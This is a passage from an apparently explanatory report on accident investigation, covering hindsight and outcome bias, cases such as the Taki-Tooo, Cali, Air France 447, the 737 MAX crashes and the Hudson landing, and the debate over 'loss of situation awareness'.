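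In the Lockhart River case, the ATSB was more cautious about the pilots than about the organizations. It acknowledged that many experts might think poor teamwork between the pilots had probably contributed, but without a cockpit voice recording, it decided it did not have enough evidence to say so. It held that a finding about one accident should not rest only on how often a factor contributes to accidents of that kind.

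### The Taki-Tooo

Investigators went further in another case with no recorded communications or electronic data from the vessel. On 14 June 2003, the charter fishing boat Taki-Tooo capsized while crossing the bar at Tillamook Bay, Oregon, a shallow area where the bay meets the ocean and waves can become dangerous. The captain and ten of the 17 passengers died.

The captain had reached the bar at about 6:45 a.m. and waited for half an hour in rough seas while three other charter boats crossed. The first two were larger than the Taki-Tooo, but the third was the same length and had a slightly less powerful engine. The captain knew that boat well because he used to own and operate it. He tried to cross at about 7:15, and a large wave capsized the Taki-Tooo.

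NTSB investigators talked to survivors and the captain's widow and looked at weather reports, observations of the bar and the captain's work history. They concluded that several things had probably influenced him: the passengers had asked for him personally, he had seen similar seas before, he had crossed in this boat before, and he had just watched others get across. They ruled out fatigue and illness after checking his sleep and medical history.

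There is good evidence for what the captain perceived and expected. He had watched the bar for half an hour, and his widow said that he had checked the marine forecasts the night before and that morning, so he must have known that the bar was rough. He then took 17 passengers across, so he almost certainly expected to make it. Local rationality is a sound guide here, because otherwise he knowingly risked drowning them and himself.

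The evidence for why he expected to cross safely is much weaker. Nobody had recorded how often he had crossed in such conditions. Investigators inferred that he had probably done so many times, based on his 26 years in the area and the number of times the bar had been closed to recreational boats. They also cited psychological research suggesting that people who have taken a risk without harm tend to expect the same result again. This makes their account plausible, but experience can also teach caution, and the captain did wait for half an hour.

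Ruling out one possible influence on the captain's decision gives only limited support to the others, because more than one could have affected him. He would be paid only if he completed the trip. Investigators found no evidence that this had affected his decision, but he could have been thinking about his pay without leaving any. Even ruling out money would not have shown that he was worried about disappointing his passengers or encouraged by the other boats.

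In an example the ATSB gives, 51% of failures in one type of engine come from a manufacturing fault, but that alone does not show that the next failure will have the same cause. Similarly, research showing that experienced people often press on with a plan does not establish why this captain did. By the standard the ATSB applied in its Lockhart River investigation, investigators could have reported that he knew about the rough sea and expected to get across, but probably not that his passengers had influenced him. A record of how often he had turned back in similar seas, with and without paying passengers, would have been a better test of their influence.

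## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment, and what corrects for it

The captain of the Taki-Tooo decided to take a boat full of passengers across a rough bar. The boat capsized and eleven people died. The captains of three other charter boats made the same decision that morning, but they got across and nobody investigated them. Investigators nearly always start from a bad outcome, and knowing it can distort their judgment. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because its result was bad, even though it was based on the same information. An investigator with hindsight bias might think the captain should have expected to capsize. One with outcome bias might accept that the risk had looked small and still rate the decision as poor because people died.

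### Hindsight bias in the laboratory

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, and for most of them that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

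Students who had read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed more probable in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

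The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. One group of students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale, giving it 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Accident investigators make similar judgments when they decide which facts belong in a report.

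Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake, because the fact that something happened is some evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff addressed this objection in other experiments. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average. He asked another 94 to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who had read an outcome gave it 8.7 points more than those who had not. Much like investigators, they had to work out what people who didn't know the outcome had expected.

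FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), may be related to this one, because both also examined depressive symptoms.

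The effect is therefore less reliable than its reputation suggests, at least for short passages about distant events. These experiments can't show how large it is for an investigator who has spent months with the wreckage and the victims' families. If it were around ten points for investigators too, it would matter most in close cases. It could raise a finding from 57% to 67%, just over the ATSB's threshold for "probably", but it would not make a remote possibility look obvious.

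### Outcome bias, in students and in anaesthetists

Researchers have to keep the odds fixed to isolate outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the odds in both versions.

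Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the matched pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey also asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias, giving higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

A later experiment used gambles, where participants had no reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than they did. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

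Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. This exception applies to many accident investigations. If investigators can't tell whether a ship's officer saw a warning, the fact that the ship ran aground is weak evidence that he didn't. Once they have established what he knew, the grounding is no longer evidence about how good his decision was.

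Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. This gap is wider than in the original study, perhaps because participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Most thought the outcome should count, which means many were using it deliberately. But even the 44 who thought it should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96). Neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so it is unclear how much the failure lowered the ratings and how much the success raised them.

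Professional reviewers show the bias too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases of patient injury. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the cases came from a study of malpractice claims whose findings depended on reviewers' judgments, and the study's leaders wanted to know whether those judgments were biased.

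Caplan and colleagues wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury became temporary. These are large effects among people judging the kind of work they do themselves. However, the anaesthetists worked alone from short summaries. A team with full records and time to argue might do better, although this study gives no reason to assume so.

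### Hindsight in the Cali investigation

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The crew of the Boeing 757 had accepted a controller's offer of a different runway, which required a faster descent and a new approach. One pilot meant to set a course for the Rozo radio beacon but selected another, near Bogotá, that had the same identifying letter in the flight computer. The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains.

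Dekker uses the Colombian accident report and a submission from Boeing to show how hindsight enters an investigation. One way is that investigators regroup scattered evidence around a theme. The Colombian investigators thought the crew had been in a hurry. They cited the captain's request at 21:26 to "keep the speed up in the descent", and an exchange ten minutes later in which the pilots took four seconds to accept the new runway. Dekker objects that the evidence of haste came from more than half an hour of flight, and that each remark had its own context. In his view, the investigators knew how the flight had ended, picked a theme that connected its late start with the crash, and then found evidence for it.

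Dekker goes too far in calling the result a tautology. When the pilots accepted the runway, the copilot said "we'll have to scramble to get down", which is good evidence that he expected to be rushed from then on. It is much weaker evidence that haste caused the wrong computer entry, because a pilot with plenty of time could have picked the same beacon. To test the theme of haste, investigators would have to look as hard for unhurried behaviour between the remark and the entry as they did for hurried behaviour.

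Investigators also list what people could have done to avoid the accident. At Cali, the crew could have refused the new runway. Dekker's other example is the NTSB's report on the 1994 crash at Charlotte, where the pilots discussed wind shear before flying into it. The NTSB wrote that the aircraft could have got through if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker points out that this does not explain why they didn't. A list of missed chances also makes the flight look like a series of wrong choices, though carrying on may not have felt like a choice to the pilots.

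He is right that such statements explain nothing about the crew, but investigators need them to determine whether a lapse made any difference. The stopping-distance calculation for the Uber crash in Tempe was one such statement.

The third route is to judge people by what they should have noticed. Boeing listed the indications that would have told the Cali crew the aircraft was turning left:

- The map display, if the pilots had selected it, would have shown a path curving away from the intended direction.
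- A needle on another display would have shown that the aircraft was left of its course to Cali.
- The attitude display would have shown a bank of about 16 degrees.
- All the heading indicators would have been moving.
- A pointer might have shown the direction of the Rozo beacon, if the crew had tuned it in.

As the manufacturer, Boeing had an interest in showing that its cockpit had given the pilots enough information. Its list establishes at most which data were available, not which were observable to two pilots busy preparing a new approach in the dark. Two of the items also depend on settings that Boeing was not sure about. A pilot who did see the bank or the moving headings could also have taken them for a turn he had asked for.

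The cockpit voice recording is better evidence than Boeing's list, which describes the displays and not the crew. Soon after the turn began, the pilots asked each other where they were and where they were heading. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong (level 1) but did not understand what it was (level 2).

Investigators can use written rules in the same way as a list of cues. According to the Colombian report, one pilot made the computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedure. Dekker replies that people depart from written procedure almost everywhere, including on flights that end well. Investigators would therefore need to know how often crews skip this check before saying that skipping it set this crew apart. Skipping it was still a departure from the standard, and the check exists to catch errors like this one.

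### Warnings, alternatives and blind review

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little to reduce hindsight bias. When Fischhoff tried it, the bias shrank only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help either. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study in which Fischhoff explained the bias to participants and told them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

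Asking people how else events could have turned out works better. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues write in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* that several researchers have neutralized hindsight bias this way. They asked whether people can learn to do this unprompted for new outcomes, which would be more useful to an investigator working alone.

An agency can build the prompt into its procedures. The ATSB's tables of evidence for and against each finding are similar, as is BEA's list of reasons why the pilot of Air France flight 447 might have kept pulling the nose up. However, these practices consider alternative explanations of what someone did, while the experiments mostly concern alternative outcomes, so the experiments support them only indirectly. Investigators would match the experiments more closely if they wrote out how the Cali flight could have landed safely after the same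 wrong entry, for instance because one pilot questioned the turn ten seconds after it began. This would show how much the disaster depended on what happened after the mistake.

Withholding the outcome is more reliable, since reviewers can't be swayed by something they don't know. The anaesthetists' ratings suggest that the benefit could be large, although Caplan and colleagues compared two outcomes with each other, not with a case whose outcome was withheld. For an accident, investigators could give experienced operators the record up to a certain moment and ask what they would expect next and what they would do.

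Such a review is hard to keep blind. Reviewers will recognize a famous accident, and even with an obscure one they will guess that something went wrong because they have been asked to review it. Mixing in records of uneventful trips would make guessing harder. The person who prepares the file also knows the outcome, and Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that this affects which facts seem worth including. For example, giving the beacon's identifying letter its own line in a file on the Cali crash would draw reviewers' attention to it. A fairer file would reproduce everything the crew had in front of them at the time, including whatever turned out not to matter.

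### The substitution test

Another remedy is the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularized and credited to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the operator with another person of similar training and experience, and ask whether that person, seeing events as they appeared at the time, would probably have acted differently. If not, it makes little sense to blame the individual, and the cause more likely lies in the equipment, the training or the working conditions.

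The test focuses on the right question, but the people answering it know how the case ended. They are in much the same position as Fischhoff's 94 students, who overestimated how likely uninformed people had thought the outcome was.

Aiyer and colleagues asked a question even closer to the substitution test: whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the heart operation. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.04 when the operation had succeeded and 3.78 when it had failed. The difference is small, and the researchers had not planned this analysis, but it would still worry an operator, because a bad result made an identical decision seem less normal. There is no good evidence that the substitution test removes hindsight or outcome bias when people answer by imagining the situation.

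Even an accurate answer to the test shows only how someone compares with their peers. On the Royal Majesty, the other officers had also missed the letters on the GPS display, so a replacement from the same ship would probably have missed them too. This suggests that the second officer was no worse than his colleagues in this respect, but it doesn't show that their watchkeeping was good. The test also concerns what people do, not what they know.

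### Crews who met the same fault

Investigators can make the substitution test much stronger by finding out what other operators did. For flight 447, BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising.

| | 13 earlier flights | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All | Yes |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None, as far as the data and the crews' accounts show | No |
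| Stall warning sounded | Nine | Yes |
| Change of altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea |
| Stayed within the aircraft's safe flying limits | All | No |

None of the crews in the comparison group of 13 flights called for the procedure. Accounts from 17 crews in similar situations, including two from that group, help explain why. Some found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others saw no use for one titled "unreliable airspeed" because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. An investigator who singled out the crew of flight 447 for this omission would be judging them by a standard that no crew in the group had met.

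The sustained climb was unusual. In the earlier cases, the pilots flying gave priority to the flight path and held the aircraft level or descended. The five deliberate descents all followed a stall warning. Not all of these crews had an easier failure. On one flight the false readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, whereas on flight 447 the right-hand probe stayed clear after about 40 seconds.

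In 2003, at least two probes iced up on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM. BEA described this flight separately from the 13 because there was no report from the crew. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. Each time, the crew pushed the nose firmly down, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of flight 447 also responded to the failure with violent nose-up inputs, but did not reverse them when the warning sounded.

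This is good evidence about what crews usually did, and it makes the flying pilot's inputs harder to explain by the failure alone, but it doesn't show what he understood. The comparison is also biased toward crews who survived, because only they can give accounts.

The Boeing 737 MAX allows a closer comparison, but of far fewer crews. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a faulty sensor that overstated its angle of attack. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. It also triggered MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

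The captain compared the displays, decided his own were wrong and handed control to the copilot. After the aircraft had trimmed itself nose-down several times, the captain switched off the electric trim, the motor that adjusts the tail. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not switch off the trim, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

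The first crew's success shows that a crew could survive the fault, but it is little evidence of how many would, or that the second crew should have done the same. The first crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was travelling off duty and could watch and think while the others flew. They found a switch that stopped the effects of MCAS without identifying MCAS itself. The captain's written report afterwards mentioned the disagreeing displays but not the shaking column or the switched-off trim, so the next crew did not receive the most useful information he had.

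A third crew met a similar fault in March 2019 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then Boeing had told airlines to switch off the trim in this situation, which is what had saved the first Lion Air crew. The pilots did so but could not trim the aircraft by hand, and it crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

### Simulator replays

Boeing had in effect carried out a substitution test on the 737 MAX before any of these flights. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it promptly, and Boeing checked this with pilots in a simulator. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that the simulator sessions had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that could cause it, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking column and alerts about speed and altitude. It also found that the crews on the two fatal flights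 and the one before them had not responded as Boeing assumed.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts from a failure would together affect pilots' responses. A replay after an accident should likewise include all the alerts. If investigators reproduce only the fault they know to be important, they remove the hardest part of the crew's task, which was to work out which fault mattered.

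A replay can also go wrong because the pilots know what is coming. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. To find out whether he could have reached a runway, the NTSB briefed pilots fully on the manoeuvre and had them attempt it in a simulator.

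In 15 usable simulator runs, the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight landed safely. Those figures alone could make Sullenberger's decision to land on the river look unnecessarily risky, because they leave out the time he needed to respond to a failure he had not known was coming. After birds disabled his engines, he had to recognize what had happened, find out whether either engine would restart, and decide where to go. In the one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, the aircraft crashed. The NTSB concluded that the immediate turns did not reflect these real demands, and that landing on the river had given the people aboard the best chance of surviving.

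The single delayed run is weak evidence, since a delay of 20 seconds might have ended differently. It was also easier than the real flight, because the pilot knew during the delay what he would do afterward. The seven failures among the immediate turns are stronger evidence. Those pilots knew about the emergency in advance and lost no time deciding, yet they failed to reach a runway in nearly half of their attempts, so nobody could reasonably have expected an unprepared crew to do better.

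Replays with informed pilots are therefore most useful when the pilots fail. If they succeed, the replay shows only that the aircraft could have made it, much as the police test in Tempe showed only what a forewarned driver could see. To learn what an ordinary crew would have done, investigators would need to test several crews, reproduce every alarm, and introduce the failure during a session the pilots believed was about something else. Even then, the crews would be more alert than on a routine flight, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

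## Counting lost awareness as a cause, and the dispute over it

Replays and comparisons with other crews test a finding about one accident. To learn how often operators miss or misunderstand something, and which kind of failure is most common, researchers sort the failures in large numbers of finished reports into categories. The usual name for all of these failures is "loss of situation awareness". Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, writes that the phrase appeared in 85% of the reports Australia's accident investigators produced in 1996. He thinks the phrase explains nothing and harms operators. Other researchers have defended it for different reasons.

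### Sorting errors by level

Endsley turned her three levels into a taxonomy of errors. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley applied it to incidents that aviation staff had voluntarily reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US database. They found 262 errors in 143 incidents. The percentages in the table are theirs. The examples are cases described earlier in this report, and some fit only on one reading of the evidence.

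| Level | Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | 13% | Flight 447's displays did not show the angle of attack |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | 11% | The small letters SOL and DR on the Royal Majesty |
| 1 | Operator did not monitor or observe the data | 35% | The Uber operator looking down in Tempe |
| 1 | Data misperceived | 9% | A sailor on the Vincennes misreading an altitude |
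| 1 | Data forgotten | 8% | Degani forgetting that his cruise control was on |
| 2 | Mental model missing or incomplete | 7% | 737 MAX pilots whose manuals did not explain MCAS |
| 2 | Wrong mental model used | 6% | A pilot thinking that an A330 in alternate law cannot stall |
| 2 | Too much reliance on what is usual | 5% | A driver assuming that a stopped car is moving with the traffic |
| 2 | Other | 2% | |
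| 3 | Trend projected too far | 1% | Degani expecting his car to keep slowing down |
| 3 | Other, including a poor mental model | 2% | |

About 76% of the errors were at level 1. In 35% of all the errors, the information was there and the operator did not attend to it. Nearly a quarter concerned data that were missing or hard to detect, which is a fault in the equipment or in how people pass on information. The 76% figure therefore does not show that operators mostly fail by not looking, though researchers often quote it as evidence of this.

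Degani's incident appears in the table twice, and it could appear a third time, because his car did not display the stored speed. A coder could accurately file it under either "not available", which puts the blame on the car, or "forgotten", which puts it on the driver.

Jones and Endsley found their incidents by searching the database for the words "situational awareness", so their counts do not show how common such errors are among incidents in general. The reports also came from people describing their own mistakes. People can fairly easily report a reading they missed and later found out about, but it is much harder for them to notice that their whole picture of the situation was wrong, so level 2 errors are probably undercounted. Coders who assign an error to the level where it began will also shift the count towards level 1, since missing data usually lead to misunderstanding.

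*Everything was fine* (Roberts, Flin and Cleland, 2015) cites earlier research that found a similar pattern in offshore drilling, where 67% of awareness errors were at level 1. Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list poor awareness as a major causal factor in 88% of the airline accidents associated with human error between 1989 and 1992. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because when people made a mistake before an accident, a reader who knows the outcome can nearly always find something they had not taken in.

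In one study of aircraft accidents that Endsley reports, 26.6% involved a poor decision by a crew that seemed to have adequate awareness. So the coders did not attribute every mistake to lost awareness, though they still had to judge from a report what the crew had known.

### What agreement between coders shows

Roberts and colleagues give an unusually full account of how such coding works in their study of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, where a blowout killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010. Hours earlier, the drill crew had lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs of a leak to test whether it was sealed. The crew wrongly concluded that the well was stable.

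The researchers built a timeline of the crew's last shift from ten sources, mostly official and company reports along with trial testimony. They then read the accounts of the tests step by step and marked each passage that matched a component of their model of a driller's awareness, such as expectation, distraction or the driller's mental model of the well. When sources contradicted each other, they followed the report by the chief counsel to the presidential commission, which was the most detailed and took no legal side.

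For the first test, a second person coded two of the reports independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Roberts and colleagues obtained 0.738. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, the coders would have agreed on about 87% of the items. However, the first author had trained the second coder and coded the remaining hours alone.

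Good agreement shows that two people read the same reports in the same way, but the reports could still be wrong about the crew. Several of the people whose thoughts mattered most had died, and Roberts and colleagues say that they inferred mental processes from survivors' accounts and took their sources at face value. They mark one item as level 1 while writing that it is unclear whether the crew knew about it.

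There was some direct evidence of what the crew believed. The paper's title comes from testimony by a senior supervisor, Randy Ezell, about a phone call at 9:20 p.m. with Jason Anderson, a supervisor on the shift. They discussed the test, and Ezell recalled being told that everything was fine. This evidence of belief depends on Ezell's memory but not on the blowout, and adding more coders could not have supplied it.

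### Air France 447 as a network

Other researchers code reports without assigning awareness to individuals. They hold that awareness is distributed, meaning it belongs to a whole system of people and devices and lies in the information passed between them. Salmon, Walker and Stanton applied this view to flight 447 in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*.

They divided the accident into three phases: until the autopilot disconnected, from then until the captain returned, and from his return to the impact. For each phase they drew a network of linked concepts. For example, one sentence in the BEA report states that the pilot flying mentioned the tropical weather zone ahead, turbulence and the choice of flight level in his briefing. The analyst extracted the concepts "briefing", "weather zone", "turbulence" and "flight level" from it, and linked the first to each of the others.

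The analyst also listed missing concepts, meaning information that the report suggested the crew or the cockpit systems should have had. These lists are supposed to show what awareness the system had lost.

A second analyst then joined the first, and they recoded the report and settled their differences by discussion. A third analyst worked independently and matched them in 91% of cases for concepts present in the networks and 75% for missing concepts. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, so they cannot be compared with a kappa. Nobody compared the links. Salmon and colleagues write that this was beyond the scope of the study and that they met little disagreement when finalizing the networks, but the omission is serious because in their theory awareness lies in the links.

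The larger difficulty is that the list of missing concepts was made in hindsight. Salmon and colleagues worked from a translated voice transcript and the analysis section of the BEA report, which gives BEA's interpretation of the flight. They describe the missing concepts as information the pilots could have used to prevent the outcome. The 75% agreement therefore means that the analysts largely agreed about what BEA thought, after three years of work, would have helped.

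Coding also removed some of BEA's caution. BEA wrote that the monitoring pilot was "not necessarily aware" of his colleague's nose-up inputs, of how close the aircraft was to its limits, or of the change to alternate law, but all three were coded as missing concepts. Yet by BEA's own account, he mentioned the change to alternate law while reading out the messages on the central screen, so he had evidently seen it, though he may not have understood what it implied.

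The method is more useful for tracing how information failed to reach someone. Salmon and colleagues call each exchange of information a transaction and describe four ways in which one can fail:

- It is absent, as when no indication told the crew that the speed probes had frozen.
- It is inappropriate, as when the probes sent false speeds to the cockpit systems.
- It is incomplete, as when the copilots gave the returning captain only part of the story.
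- It is misunderstood, as the stall warning seems to have been.

Eight of the 15 examples listed involve equipment, and seven involve only people. This is a fair correction to an account that focuses on the pilots, and it leads to practical proposals, such as sidesticks that let each pilot feel what the other is doing. But the network can include only facts that are in the BEA report. It also treats very different gaps alike. The crew had no way to read the angle of attack, whereas the stall warning sounded in the cockpit for 54 seconds.

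### The charge of circularity

The dispute over the label is nearly as old as the research. At the 1995 conference that produced Garland and Endsley's volume, Charles Billings objected that situation awareness was a construct, an idea researchers devised to organize their observations. He added that "constructs can't cause anything!", as Dekker recalls in HindSight (2016), a safety magazine published by the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol.

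John Flach made a related point about circular reasoning the same year in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*. In Dekker's retelling, an investigator asks why a pilot lost situation awareness and hears that the pilot was complacent. When the investigator asks how anyone knows this, the answer is that the pilot lost situation awareness, so each claim is the only evidence for the other.

Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They called complacency and loss of situation awareness folk models, meaning common-sense labels that pass for scientific explanations. They argued that such labels replace one vague term with another, cannot be shown to be false, and are easily applied to situations they do not fit.

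Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can check it against a ground truth. For example, Degani drove safely for ten miles without remembering his cruise control, and a pilot who understands a situation perfectly may still handle the aircraft badly. Awareness is also distinct from workload, which matters in practice because an overloaded operator needs fewer tasks, while one who lacks information needs a better display.

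This answers Flach and Hollnagel's objection wherever someone has measured awareness, as in a SAGAT experiment. The theory can be tested there, because it would be undermined if low scores did not go with later mistakes. After an accident, investigators have no score. Thirty years of sound experiments do not justify inferring low awareness from the mistake and then using it to explain the mistake, which is the circular reasoning Flach described.

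Counting studies can avoid this circularity if they compare groups. Dekker objects, with some reason, to the causal language in research by Florian Jentsch and colleagues (1999), which linked loss of awareness to more incidents when the captain was flying than when the first officer was. But the record of who was flying doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of awareness, and a difference between the two groups needs an explanation. Flying may leave less attention for everything else, or first officers may hesitate to correct a captain, and researchers could test either explanation.

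### What they knew then and what we know now

Dekker's 2015 article begins with De Winter's attempt to end the dispute. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, De Winter (2014) proposed that concepts such as situation awareness are mainly operational. On this view, they are defined by how researchers measure them, do not describe something real inside the operator, and are justified if the measurements predict something. Situation awareness is then a little like a consumer price index, which is defined by how it is calculated.

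De Winter added the condition that suitable ways of measuring must exist, which he did not take for granted. He studied the NASA-TLX, a popular questionnaire on mental workload, and found no sign that researchers had been improving it. He thought it had come to dominate because it was already widely used.

Dekker answers that nobody outside the laboratory uses these concepts operationally. Investigators and courts treat a loss of awareness as a real event in a person's head that caused an accident. In his view, the phrase means only "what you knew then versus what I know now." Anyone can find a difference between the two afterwards, because no one is ever aware of everything in a situation.

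That is a good answer to de Winter for accidents, and de Winter's own condition strengthens it. If measurement gives the concept its meaning, then a verdict about an operator whose awareness nobody measured has very little meaning. The answer does not weaken de Winter's defence of the concept in experiments.

Dekker's description of the phrase is too sweeping, though. The second officer of the Royal Majesty was wrong about where his ship was, and he would have been just as wrong if it had missed the shoal. His error did not depend on hindsight, but investigators used hindsight to choose the ship's position from the hundreds of things he did not know that evening. Nadine Sarter and David Woods made a similar observation in 1995. In *Situation awareness* (2015), an editorial on the dispute, Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote them as saying that it seems futile to list the most important contents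 of situation awareness, because what matters depends on the context. A SAGAT researcher avoids this problem by writing the questions beforehand, but an investigator has to choose them after the incident.

Endsley replied to her critics twice that year. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (Endsley, 2015), she reviewed the published criticisms and argued that they were based on misreadings of her model. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, in the exchange with Dekker she defended awareness as a valid and distinct concept that helps designers find what to improve, and denied that using it implies blaming the operator.

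Endsley's own taxonomy supports her denial that the concept of situation awareness is inherently about blame. Someone who uses the concept to find that the data were unavailable has found a reason to change the display. Her reply therefore answers the claim about blame, but not Dekker's complaint about how prosecutors and investigators use the phrase. It also offers no method for determining what an operator knew when their awareness was not measured.

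In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary on Endsley, Flach (2015) traced the problem to the underlying theories of mind. He contrasted theories that treat mind and situation as two separate systems with those that treat the mind as a means of adapting to what a situation demands. Dekker is criticizing the first kind when he objects to picturing the mind as an imperfect mirror of the world. His objection applies more to the theory than to the investigations, because an investigator can ask whether an officer believed that his ship was in the shipping lanes without taking a view on whether the mind mirrors the world.

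### Do systems lose awareness?

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, accepted nearly all of Dekker's criticism but drew a different conclusion. They proposed keeping the concept of situation awareness but treating its loss as a failure of the system rather than of a person. In their view, investigators should start with the system and work inwards, asking why information failed to reach the person who needed it. Investigators would then be studying exchanges of information, so they would no longer have to determine what was in anyone's mind.

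Their main example is a collision near Kerang, Victoria, Australia, on 5 June 2007. A truck drove into the path of a passenger train at a level crossing, and 11 passengers died. The official investigators ruled out the train, the truck, the road and the warning equipment as causes. They wrote that the driver had not responded adequately to the warnings "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving, alleging that he had failed to keep a proper lookout, and a jury acquitted him.

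Salmon and colleagues found several factors that the official account had not listed as causes. News of earlier near misses at the crossing had not spread. A risk assessment had not rated the crossing high enough for an early upgrade to full barriers, funding for upgrades was limited, and objects beside the crossing hid approaching trains. The driver had used the route about once a week for seven years without meeting a train there. These findings help explain how a driver could reach the crossing without expecting a train, and they improve on "reasons not determined".

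They then conclude that the system, not the driver, had lost awareness. But their account still depends on what the driver perceived, because they write that he checked the lights and did not perceive them to be flashing. If he had seen the lights flashing and tried to beat the train, the near misses and the risk assessment would still be worth fixing, but they would explain his driving much less well. The distributed view gives investigators more places to look, but they still have to ask what the operator saw.

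Attributing the loss of awareness to the system also does not avoid circularity as easily as Salmon and colleagues suggest. In their rewrite of Flach's dialogue, the system loses awareness because awareness is an emergent property, one that arises from the parts together, and we know it is emergent because it does not reduce to individual cognition. This describes what kind of thing awareness is supposed to be, but it does not explain why the system at Kerang lost awareness that day, because awareness would be just as emergent in a system that never had an accident.

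Endsley rejects the idea that devices have awareness. In her view, data in a display or a report are only data until someone takes them in. Some of what the distributed theorists write is open to this objection. In their paper on flight 447, they write that the speed probes "lost awareness" of the aircraft's speed. An engineer would say that the probes iced up and gave false readings, which is a complete explanation without any mention of awareness. But much of the dispute is about the word "awareness", since both sides want to know which information existed, where it was and whom it failed to reach, and either could describe the frozen probes as a case of unavailable data.

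### The phrase in courts and inquests

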